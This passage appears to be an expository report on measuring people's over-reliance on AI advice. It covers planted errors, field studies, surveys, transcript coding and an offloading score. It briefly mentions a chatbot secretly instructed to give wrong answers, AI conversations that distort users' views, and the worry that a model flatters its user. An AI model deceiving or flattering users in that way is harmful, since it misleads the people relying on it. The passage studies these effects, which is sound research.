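The best errors to plant are the AI's own past mistakes. The insurer might reuse a claim where the AI read a €1,400 invoice as €4,100, or one where it missed an exclusion in the policy. It should take these from random audits where it can, because complaints and overrides reveal only mistakes that somebody noticed. The file must also contain evidence against the advice, since otherwise a clerk's acceptance of it is not evidence of over-reliance.

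To measure how hard each claim is, the insurer can have other clerks decide the same claims without any advice. If nine in ten of them get a claim right, a clerk who gets it wrong after seeing bad advice was probably misled by it. If only half get it right, she might have made the mistake anyway. The test should include both easy and hard claims, and some unusual claims on which the AI's advice is right. Without these unusual claims, a clerk who rejects the advice whenever a claim looks odd would get a perfect score.

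Planting errors more often produces a result faster but disturbs the clerks' work more. If the AI errs in 2 per cent of claims and the insurer plants another 20 errors per 1,000, clerks see almost twice as many errors as before and may reasonably start to trust the AI less. Planting one error in every 200 claims disturbs their work less, but reaching 81 errors then takes 16,200 claims, or about sixteen weeks for an office that decides 1,000 claims a week. Planting errors at this rate saves the auditors work but does not produce a result sooner.

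An invented claim puts no customer at risk. If the insurer alters the advice on a real claim, the software must hold the clerk's decision until a supervisor confirms or corrects it, and the delay must not make the insurer miss a deadline. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the test. An invented customer with no earlier correspondence is easy to spot, and a clerk who phones the garage on the invoice will learn that it has no record of the car. The insurer can avoid such calls by using claims that clerks normally settle from the file alone. Each planted error should go to only a few people before the insurer retires it, because colleagues may tell each other about it.

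After the decision, the insurer reveals the test and shows the clerk what she missed. Telling her immediately teaches her more, but waiting until the end of the week makes it harder for her to guess which claims are tests. The insurer should remove the planted cases from its ordinary statistics and from any data the supplier uses to improve the AI.

The report should give counts and an interval, for example that staff let through 57 of 81 planted errors, or 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 79. It should also give the share of correct advice that staff rejected. Results for individuals need particular care because each person sees few planted errors. Even if a clerk catches all ten of hers, the interval for the share she lets through extends to 28 per cent.

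### Airport screening and rare targets

Airports have used a similar test for over two decades. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag, and a message then reveals that the threat was not real. Over many shifts, the airport measures what share of the projected threats each screener detects. The fake image endangers no passengers, and the screener can look again at the real bag. However, the test measures vigilance rather than reliance, because the screener searches the image without a recommendation that she might wrongly accept.

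Research on such searches suggests that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found far fewer misses when people could correct the answer they had just given. Some misses may therefore come from the habit of pressing "no", in which case an undo button would help more than telling people to pay attention.

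In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a breast-screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a special session, they missed 12 per cent. Cancer was much more common in that session than in ordinary screening, but the radiologists also knew that they were taking part in a study, which may explain some of the difference. Staff tested in an afternoon session where half the advice is wrong will probably also look more careful than they are on an ordinary day. The size of the effect may not carry over, because checking a recommendation is a different task from finding a shape in an image.

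### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

Experimenters can control how often an AI gives wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind at once. Participants could choose whether to consult a version of ChatGPT on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

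In the first of three experiments, 238 people could consult the chatbot and 121 worked without it. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

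The third experiment added a bonus for each right answer and feedback after each puzzle on whether the participant's answer was right. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that participants solved.

| Experiment | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

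The 79.8 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence. People without it got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer, so many who "followed" the wrong advice would have given that answer anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points, but that average includes people who never opened the chat. If the advice had no effect on them, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points among those who did. The difference was similar in the second experiment. Participants who used the chatbot at least twice and had no time limit solved 20.4 per cent of the puzzles on which it was wrong, while participants solved 46.9 per cent of the puzzles they had to do without it.

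Shaw and Nave also sort the cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Across all three experiments, people gave the chatbot's answer in 73.2 per cent of these cases, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. People rejected it and were right in 19.7 per cent, and rejected it and were still wrong in 7.1 per cent. But the surrender count includes anyone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then found that the chatbot agreed. Recording participants' answers before they consulted the chatbot would have separated these people from those who did no thinking of their own.

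The bonus and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. They also made people slightly more likely to follow right advice, so participants did not simply become suspicious. Shaw and Nave conclude that bonuses and feedback reduce cognitive surrender. However, the bonus and feedback also raised people's scores without the AI by 22 points, which suggests that they were trying harder at everything. Wrong advice lowered their scores by about 19 points compared with working alone, against 12 points for people without bonus or feedback. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the advice had become less harmful. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and few offices could give workers feedback within seconds.

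A time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy from 51.9 to 38.9 per cent when the chatbot was available. Once people had asked for advice, they followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3 per cent) as without it (74.6 per cent).

Asking people how confident they were would not have exposed the problem. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. People's more confident answers were still somewhat more likely to be correct.

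### Doctors with faulty advice

Professionals who know their subject might be harder to mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the physicians in each group consulted the advice.

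Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored both the diagnosis and the reasoning. Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those given faulty advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the difference on the other three would be about 28 points.

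The researchers attribute this to automation bias, but the trial had no group without AI. Some of the gap may therefore come from sound advice helping one group rather than faulty advice misleading the other. A physician who ignored the faulty advice and missed a difficult diagnosis on her own would also have lowered her group's score. The trial does show that the quality of the advice still affected scores after 20 hours of training.

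A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers suggest that such cues preserve clinical judgement. An equally good explanation is that the physicians followed the traffic light, which was a second piece of AI advice. To tell these explanations apart, a trial would need cases in which the traffic light is wrong.

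Planted errors may be more persuasive if reviewers have first learned to trust the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms. The suggestions, supposedly from a new AI product, were all correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly, so experience gave some protection. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, an alarming rate for a product in use, and it is hard to know whether rarer errors would have fooled the radiologists more or less often.

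### Nurses and joint testing

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten past cases from intensive care. They worked without AI, with an AI-predicted probability of an emergency, with AI annotations on the patient's data, or with both. They rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. A good nurse would give high ratings to patients who were about to have an emergency and low ratings to the others.

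In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that nurses did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well nurses without AI told emergencies from other cases. A loss of 100 per cent would mean that nurses could no longer tell them apart, and a larger loss would mean that they worried more about the wrong patients. Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect.

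The AI did badly on some cases that nurses without AI found easy, and nurses who saw its misleading predictions on those cases followed them instead of correcting them. This is stronger evidence of harm than the physician trial provides, because the researchers measured how nurses performed without AI. However, the figures describe the extremes, and from them we can't tell how much the AI would help or harm over a year of ordinary patients. Nearly all participants were students, and none could see the patients in person.

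The researchers developed what they call joint activity testing from these experiments. They propose two minimum requirements for AI in safety-critical work: organisations should measure people and AI together, and they should use a range of difficult cases in which the AI does well, moderately and badly. They report results separately for each level of AI performance, because an average can hide a rare disaster behind many small gains. They concede in AI Frontiers that the method is slower and more expensive than automatic tests of an AI alone, and takes considerable expertise. They are building software to make it easier, so they have an interest in its adoption, but the requirements are still sensible.

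An insurer can adopt the main idea cheaply. It could choose 30 past claims: ten on which the AI did well, ten on which it was borderline and ten on which it was wrong. Each clerk would assess half of the claims in each group with the AI's advice and half without it. The difference in results between the two halves estimates how the advice affects the clerks. However, the test would take place in a meeting room and would have the same weakness as any other session in which errors are common.

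### A fault in the software

Sometimes an AI makes errors that nobody planted, and records show how staff responded. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines such a fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to have reports of possible neglect or maltreatment investigated. In August 2016 the county introduced software that uses public records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the software marks the investigation as mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

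For some time the software used wrong data, often zeros in place of the recorded values, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low, though most were close to correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017.

Workers ordered an investigation in 66 per cent of all cases marked as mandatory, but in only 57 per cent of those the software had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they ordered an investigation in almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and in around 30 per cent of the others. These decisions seem to have been sound, since social workers then opened a case in more than half of the investigations that followed an underestimate in this range, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

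The workers took account of the software's scores. After its introduction, the share of the highest-risk cases that they sent for investigation rose from 58 to 71 per cent, while the overall share stayed at about 45 per cent. They still departed from the score when it was wrong, as an organisation would hope. They were less successful with scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers clearly corrected these only in the highest range.

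The conditions were favourable because workers could still look up the correct records and had learned to decide without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired after the software arrived would do as well. The software also gave no explanation of its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded workers they did not need to open the records.

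The comparison also has problems. The "correct" score is what the model would have produced with the right data, and the model can still be wrong about a family. Some records also changed after the call, for instance when officials identified a different adult as the perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the software fault did. But if an investigation led to new entries, the recalculated score would partly reflect the worker's decision to investigate, and she would seem to have spotted an error that nobody could have seen at the time.

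Other organisations can use the same design whenever they find a fault in their software. They need to keep the advice exactly as staff saw it, along with the data it was based on. If the supplier overwrites the old scores when it repairs the fault, the evidence is lost.

### Taking the AI away

Planted errors and faults show how people respond to bad advice, but not whether they could still do the work without any advice. Staff need this ability during an outage and to recognise errors. An organisation can test it by switching the AI off for a random selection of cases and comparing the results with those from an earlier test of the same kind.

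*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares doctors' unaided examinations before and after their centres introduced AI. Four Polish centres had adopted an AI that points out possible growths during an examination of the bowel, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided examinations, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

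Shaw and Nave cite this study for the claim that repeated deference to an AI can erode unaided skill. The evidence fits that claim but does not establish it. The study did not assign the two periods at random, so the fall could also come from a different mix of patients or a heavier caseload. Even if the AI caused it, three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but looked less carefully because they were used to the system pointing things out. The patient is no better off in that case, but the remedy would be a reminder to look carefully rather than practice to regain the skill.

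An organisation that has not yet introduced its AI everywhere can get better evidence. The insurer could choose at random which offices receive the AI this year and which next year, then test staff in all of them without it on the same dates. A change in the claims or the season would affect every office, while a loss of skill caused by the AI would appear only where staff had used it. The insurer would need about 1,100 claims in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 80 to 75 per cent. It would need more if clerks in the same office tend to make the same mistakes. Every claim can be used, whether or not the AI would have been wrong about it. A fall would be a sign of overdependence, which can exist without over-reliance.

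### Objections to testing people this way

Planted errors deceive reviewers, and staff who find out by accident may feel spied on. The usual safeguard is to tell everyone beforehand that some cases will be tests, without saying which, and to reveal each test afterwards. The advance notice removes most of the deception and leaves the test usable. Shaw and Nave likewise obtained their participants' consent and explained the experiment when it was over. Consent is less free in a workplace because a clerk can hardly refuse, so the insurer should also agree with staff representatives on who sees individual results.

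The risk to clients or patients is a more serious objection. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered it ethically impossible to show hotline workers wrong scores on purpose in a randomised field trial, and it is hard to disagree when a mistake could leave a child in danger. Where a decision takes effect at once or can't be reversed, testers should use past or invented cases outside the live workflow, as the studies of physicians and nurses did. People may behave differently there, and the organisation has to accept that limitation. An insurance payment can wait a day for a supervisor to check it, so the insurer has more freedom to test in the live workflow.

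Staff who know about the tests may also become more careful. If the tests run all year at a low rate, the extra care becomes normal practice, and the score reflects it fairly. Scores from a two-week campaign would make staff look more careful than they usually are. The insurer can check for this by comparing review times and overrides on ordinary claims before and during the tests. It should also check whether staff become too suspicious of the AI. If staff who now reject 6.1 per cent of right advice began to reject 8 per cent, they would make about 17 more mistakes per 1,000 claims, and would have to catch 17 more of the AI's 100 errors to make up for them.

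Finally, planted errors may not resemble real ones. People who invent errors tend to make them either absurdly obvious or very hard to spot, while real AI errors are often mundane, such as a date taken from the wrong page. It helps to reuse real errors and to compare the test results with an audit of the AI's actual work. If clerks catch 60 per cent of planted errors but only 30 per cent of the real ones in a random sample, the planted errors are too easy. The insurer then needs harder ones and should not report the 60 per cent as the share of AI errors that its staff catch. It also has to update the planted errors when the supplier updates the AI, because the new version may read every invoice correctly but fail on something the test does not include.

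## Measuring reliance in open-ended work with chatbots and agents

Measuring reliance with planted errors, like the earlier scores, requires advice that a person can accept or reject and that somebody can mark as right or wrong. In much office work, the AI's output meets neither condition. For example, a clerk at the insurer has to tell a customer that the company will pay only part of her claim. The clerk pastes the garage's report into a chatbot and asks for a summary, then for a letter, then for a warmer tone. She rewrites two sentences and sends the result, and no log records when she accepted the advice.

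Ibrahim and colleagues trace the difficulty to how people use language models. Influence builds up over many turns, so by the time the clerk reads the draft letter, the summary has already shaped what she thinks the claim is about. She never recorded a view of her own, so nobody can calculate how often advice changed her mind. The output is also a long text that can be partly right. The letter may cite the correct clause, give the wrong amount and leave out the customer's right to appeal. A clerk who corrected the amount but missed the omission would count as having accepted wrong advice, just like a clerk who read nothing. People also use the same model for tasks with very different standards of success, and some of these tasks, such as writing a letter to a customer, have no single right answer.

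The insurer can still use part of the older method. The letter contains a few facts with right answers, such as the amount and the clause that limits it, and the clerk could enter these before she opens the chatbot. That gives an initial decision for the parts that matter most. It helps less with planning a project or writing a program, where people often turn to the AI because they have no first attempt.

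Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how far a final text departs from the AI's draft. Normalised edit distance does this by counting the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, and dividing by the length of the text. It is quite a good measure of how much of the draft a person kept, but a poor measure of how carefully they checked it. If the AI writes "The policy covers damage up to €5,000" and the clerk changes the 5 to a 3, the distance is 1 in 37, or about 0.03, although she has made the most important correction in the letter. If she rewrites every sentence in her own style but leaves the amount alone, the distance is large and the customer still gets the wrong figure. Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend tracking verification, which is more informative here. A record that the clerk opened the policy after reading the draft is some evidence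 that she checked the draft.

They also suggest judging reliance by its outcome. Over-reliance would mean relying on the model and not achieving the desired result, and under-reliance would mean working without the model and failing when only using it would have brought success. Only the second definition compares the result with what would have happened otherwise. By the first definition, the clerk over-relied if the customer appeals and wins, even if no possible letter would have held up. The definition of over-reliance needs the same comparison, and for open-ended work somebody has to estimate what the person would have done without the AI.

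### Asking people how much they rely on AI

Questionnaires leave that estimate to the person. In 2019 Merritt and colleagues published a scale of "automation-induced complacency potential", which *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites as an example of measuring reliance by self-report. As its name indicates, the scale measures a potential, and as with trust, circumstances can keep people from acting on it. A score might help an employer decide whom to train, but it does not measure what people did.

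Questions about a person's actual work come closer to behaviour. A 2026 survey asked 299 employees about what the researcher called cognitive dependency. They worked for UK organisations that had formally introduced AI tools, in six sectors from technology to the public sector. The four items included feeling confident in AI output after a brief review, deferring to it, and finding it hard to do tasks independently. Daily users reported the strongest tendencies on all four.

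The four items had a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the items of a scale, of 0.79, which implies an average correlation between the items of about 0.48. People who agreed with one item therefore tended to agree with the others, which is a reason to add the answers up. This consistency doesn't show that the total measures dependency, because people who are simply enthusiastic about AI might also agree with all four. The word "brief" adds to the doubt, because respondents could take it to mean anything from ten seconds to ten minutes, and a brief review is enough for a short text on a familiar subject.

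The survey collected answers only once and did not test how well anyone worked without AI. Daily use may have made tasks harder to do alone, or people who already found their tasks hard may have turned to AI every day.

The experiment with varied explanations found a correlation of 0.425 between reported and observed reliance, but it used simple recommendations. For longer work, Padmakumar and colleagues recorded 40 developers as they built small web applications with AI tools, estimated how much of the work each had passed to the tools, and questioned them afterwards. The estimate correlated at 0.23 with the share of the thinking that developers attributed to the AI, and at −0.37 with how far the project felt like their own. With 40 people, the 95 per cent interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.09 to 0.51, so those two measures might be unrelated. Either could be at fault,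 since the estimate from the recordings has problems too.

Trust was almost uncorrelated with the estimate (−0.07). Padmakumar and colleagues point out that 35 of the 40 developers rated their trust at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which left little variation to correlate with anything. An employer who surveys staff about a tool they all like will have the same problem.

Specific questions about recent events should do better than general ones. The insurer could ask, "For how many of your last five letters did you open the policy after reading the draft?" and compare the answers with the document log. If the two agree for most clerks, offices that don't keep a log can use the question instead. Questionnaires are also the easiest way to find out why people use AI. Some of the developers said they used it out of habit and others because they did not know how to build a feature, but a screen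 recording might look the same in both cases.

### Reading the conversations

Chatbot conversations leave a written record, so researchers don't have to rely on users' memories, and language models can now read far more of that record than people could. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a person ends up believing something false, making value judgements that are not really her own, or acting against her values.

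A transcript rarely shows a user's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for such harm. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. On the scale for actions, a conversation is mild if the user asks for input on small decisions but keeps control, and severe if the user hands over many decisions across different areas of life. A separate scale for "reliance and dependency" runs from people who treat the AI as one tool among many to people who cannot function without it.

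The most common kind of severe case, in which the AI could badly distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software development. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send the AI's messages word for word. Some users later regretted messages the AI had drafted for them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

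The low figure for software doesn't show whether programmers over-rely on AI, because the scale for actions covers decisions that involve a person's values, and help with technical tasks counts as "none" by definition. A programmer who pastes in a thousand lines of AI-written code without reading them would normally get the lowest rating. Sharma and colleagues chose this focus deliberately. They hold that losing a skill is not disempowering unless the skill is needed to see the world accurately or to act on one's values.

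The accuracy of the ratings is hard to assess at such low rates. More than 95 per cent of the grades from Sharma and colleagues' model were within one level of a human rater's on a four-level scale, but this does not establish how often the model mistakes a moderate case for a severe one. A model that answered "mild" every time would be within one level in every case that the human had not called severe, though the actual model no doubt did much better than that. If it wrongly labelled one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent rated severe. The real rate could also be higher than the reported one, because the first filter dropped roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

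Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with stronger signs of dependency also had more disempowerment potential, and they treat dependency as a sign of raised risk. However, the same model graded both from the same text, so a user who seemed needy could have received higher grades on both. They also found that, in a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were rated more favourably than average. A company that judges its chatbot by thumbs-up ratings may therefore be rewarding the behaviour it wants to detect.

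#### The same history, from 0 to 24 per cent

Individuals can try transcript coding for themselves. kit1d3's *Authority Ceding*, a free diagnostic kit by Christopher Horrocks, consists of instructions to paste into a chatbot together with one's past conversations. The chatbot then looks for five behaviours:

- asking the AI for judgements that the user is qualified to make
- accepting output without review
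- letting the AI decide the structure of the work
- belittling one's own ability compared with the AI's
- treating the AI's approval as necessary

It also divides the number of decisions the user gave up by the number the user could have made. Horrocks published 12 test runs. In two of them, ChatGPT and Claude each searched their own history with the user and found that he had given up no decisions. The table shows the other ten.

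| Conversations | Rated by | Decisions ceded | Ceded after the first sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, about a brewery | ChatGPT | 37.9% | 64.7% |
| | Claude | 50% | 82% |
| Invented, about photography | ChatGPT | 31.2% | 83.3% |
| | Claude | 43% | 75% |
| Real, with ChatGPT | DeepSeek | 24% | 45% |
| | Grok | 8% | 20% |
| | Claude | 0% | none found |
| Real, with Claude | ChatGPT | 1.2% | 1.5% |
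| | Grok | 0% | none found |
| | DeepSeek | 0% | none found |

The same real history therefore scores from 0 to 24 per cent depending on the rater. According to Horrocks's notes, the three models' ratings drew on the same passages but differed in which ones counted and how heavily. He names the denominator as the main source of disagreement, because each model applies its own definition of a decision point. If two raters both count six ceded decisions, but one counts 25 decision points and the other counts 75, their scores are 24 and 8 per cent.

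No simple correction would fix this, because Claude's harshness relative to the other raters varied. Its overall percentages were harsher than ChatGPT's for both invented conversations, and the notes describe it as consistently harsher. But after the first sign of ceding, Claude was harsher than ChatGPT on the brewery conversation and more lenient on the photography one. On the real ChatGPT history, it was the most lenient of the three raters.

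kit1d3 ranks its own methods, calling a model's review of its own history "indicative" and a review by a different company's model "definitive". The idea behind the ranking is sensible, since a model might flatter the user it has been talking to. The results don't support the word "definitive", because three outside reviews of one history gave three answers. They don't establish flattery either. ChatGPT found nothing in its own history, but neither did Claude, which had no part in it.

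Transcripts also leave out some of what users do, and a better rater cannot fix that. The kit detects uncritical acceptance from phrases such as "I wouldn't change a thing". It may therefore count a user who reads a draft closely, likes it and writes "perfect", and it misses one who copies the draft without reading it and closes the window without replying. An organisation that codes transcripts would do better to have two people mark the decision points in a sample first, and then check what the user did at each. It also needs the final version of the document that was sent out.

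### Counting the steps that AI saved

Padmakumar and colleagues, among them Ibrahim, go beyond the conversation to the whole course of the work. Their Offloading Score estimates what share of a task's steps the AI took over:

offloading score = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*

Here *n* is the number of steps the person took with the AI, and *m* is the number an average person would have needed without it. *m* equals the number of steps the person did by hand plus the number it would have taken to do the AI-assisted steps unaided.

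Suppose the clerk took eight steps to produce her letter, six on her own and two with the chatbot. Without the chatbot, summarising the garage's report would have taken four steps and drafting the letter six. Then *m* is 6 + 4 + 6 = 16, and her score is (16 − 8) ÷ 16 = 0.50. If drafting would have taken only three steps, *m* is 13 and the score falls to 0.38, though she did the same things. If she had spent four more steps comparing the chatbot's summary with the report, *n* would be 12, *m* would be 20 and the score would be 0.40. Careful checking therefore lowers the score, as one would hope, but the formula oddly counts those checks as work she would have done anyway, even though there would have been no summary to check without a chatbot.

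In practice, software records every click and key press and takes screenshots. One language model turns the recording into a list of steps, and another marks the AI-assisted steps and writes out how each would be done without AI. In one published example, a developer accepted the AI's changes for displaying a page on small screens by clicking "Accept all" a few times. The model replaced this step with nine, including opening several files, editing the layout, trying it at different screen sizes, running automatic tests and saving the changes with a descriptive note. A conscientious developer might do all of that, but one in a hurry would skip the tests, which would make *m* smaller.

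#### Forty developers with one hour or four

To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues recruited experienced American freelancers on Upwork and gave each person one of four tasks, such as building a timer for work breaks or a planner for projects. Twenty people had one hour and twenty had four hours, and all could use any AI tools. Earlier research found that people rely more on tools when time is short, so a valid score should be higher in the one-hour group. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the time limit had no effect.

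| Measure | One hour | Four hours | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading Score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of steps that involved AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| Share of final code traced to AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental demand (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

The Offloading Score was 46 per cent higher in the one-hour group (the paper's abstract gives 43). The *p*-value implies a 95 per cent interval for the difference of about 0.03 to 0.26, so the effect could be large or nearly negligible. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score captures reliance better than the usual measures, which did not distinguish between the groups.

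That conclusion is too strong, because the share of AI code was nearly three times as high in the one-hour group, and a *p* of 0.072 in a study of 40 people is weak evidence that the measure doesn't work. The count also leaves out code whose origin was unclear from the recording. The question about mental demand was a poor alternative measure. A deadline makes work more demanding and handing it to the AI makes it less so, which may be why the two groups gave the same answer.

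The second row of the table is a more serious challenge, because the share of steps that involved AI also separated the groups, and it requires no estimate of unaided work. If every AI-assisted step replaced six unaided ones, those shares would give scores of about 0.45 and 0.33, close to the published averages. This rough calculation from group averages suggests that estimating unaided work contributed little to the result. A company that only wants to compare teams could use the share of AI-assisted steps instead.

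Part of the difference may come from extra polishing by people with time to spare, rather than from handing over less to the AI. Both groups had almost the same number of AI-assisted steps, 17 on average with one hour and 18 with four, but the four-hour group did more by hand, 157 steps against 132. Other labels do suggest that the groups used the AI differently. Developers with one hour reused its output directly in 25.6 per cent of the labelled interactions, against 11.9 per cent for those with four. The four-hour group also rejected output more often, in 22.8 per cent of interactions against 15.6. However, the labelling rules count output as rejected when later steps contain no visible trace of it, so a developer who thought hard about a suggestion before dropping it gets the same label as one who forgot it.

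#### How well the unaided steps hold up

The score's distinctive features all depend on *m*, so Padmakumar and colleagues checked the invented steps in several ways. Twenty developers each judged five replacements from their own recordings. Over 85 per cent of the replacements received at least 3 out of 5 for plausibility, but 3 is the neutral midpoint. Slightly more than 60 per cent received a 4 or 5, which is a fairer measure of how often developers found the replacements plausible.

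In another check, invented workflows resembled real human workflows for the same task more than they resembled human workflows for other tasks. This suggests that they cover the right subject matter. But the score depends on the number of steps, and an invented workflow could match the topic perfectly and still have twice as many steps as anyone would take.

They also replaced some of the AI-assisted steps with unaided ones to see whether the score would fall. It has to fall, because the change raises *n* and leaves *m* the same, so only the size of the drop is informative. Replacing a random 20 per cent of the AI-assisted steps should remove about 20 per cent of the saved steps. The average score dropped by 12.9 per cent, less than it should have. The distribution of scores hardly changed when they used a different model or reworded some of the steps. Individual developers' scores could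 still have changed, though, and those are the scores a manager would be tempted to use.

For the labels describing how people used the output, two annotators agreed on 84 per cent of cases, with a reported Cohen's kappa of 0.854. These figures cannot both be right, because kappa is agreement corrected for chance and so cannot be higher than the raw agreement. The figures for the other set of labels, 78 per cent and 0.803, have the same problem. The raw agreement is respectable, but the kappas are unreliable.

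#### Developers who offloaded much and still understood their code

A high score means someone handed over much of the work, which may have been the right thing to do. To find out whether it did harm, Padmakumar and colleagues asked each developer ten questions about the finished program, such as what happens to subtasks when a user deletes the main task. A language model marked the answers against the code on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers set the minimum acceptable average at 0.33, the mark for a partially correct answer.

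Across all 40 developers, the correlation between offloading and understanding was −0.145, which could easily be due to chance. It strengthened to −0.44 when Padmakumar and colleagues left out the roughly 30 per cent of developers who had handed over a moderate or large share of the work and still understood the result. Leaving out people who don't fit a pattern always strengthens it, so the second figure needs confirmation in a new sample. Padmakumar and colleagues use that figure to set a threshold above which offloading counts as over-reliance, so the threshold needs the same confirmation.

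Five of the people the study left out said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build. One described exchanging plans with the model at length to avoid limiting themselves to "one line of thinking". The highest offloading score among the people left out was 0.65. In the group with high scores and poor understanding, four of seven said they could have done the work themselves and had used AI from habit or to save time. Some of the seven did not know that their program contained certain features. A plausible hypothesis, though based on very few people, is that what someone wants from the AI may matter more than how much work they hand over.

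Two developers with low scores told the interviewers that they would have used the tools more if they had known what the tools could do. A manager who rewarded low offloading would still have praised them. The score alone cannot identify over-reliance or under-reliance, because it does not measure whether the AI would have done the work well.

### Approving what an agent does

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions of its own. A person can hand over those actions and still supervise them. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn this off. Anthropic studied how people's supervision changed with experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development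 but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that this share exceeds 40 per cent by the time people reach 750 sessions, and that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users.

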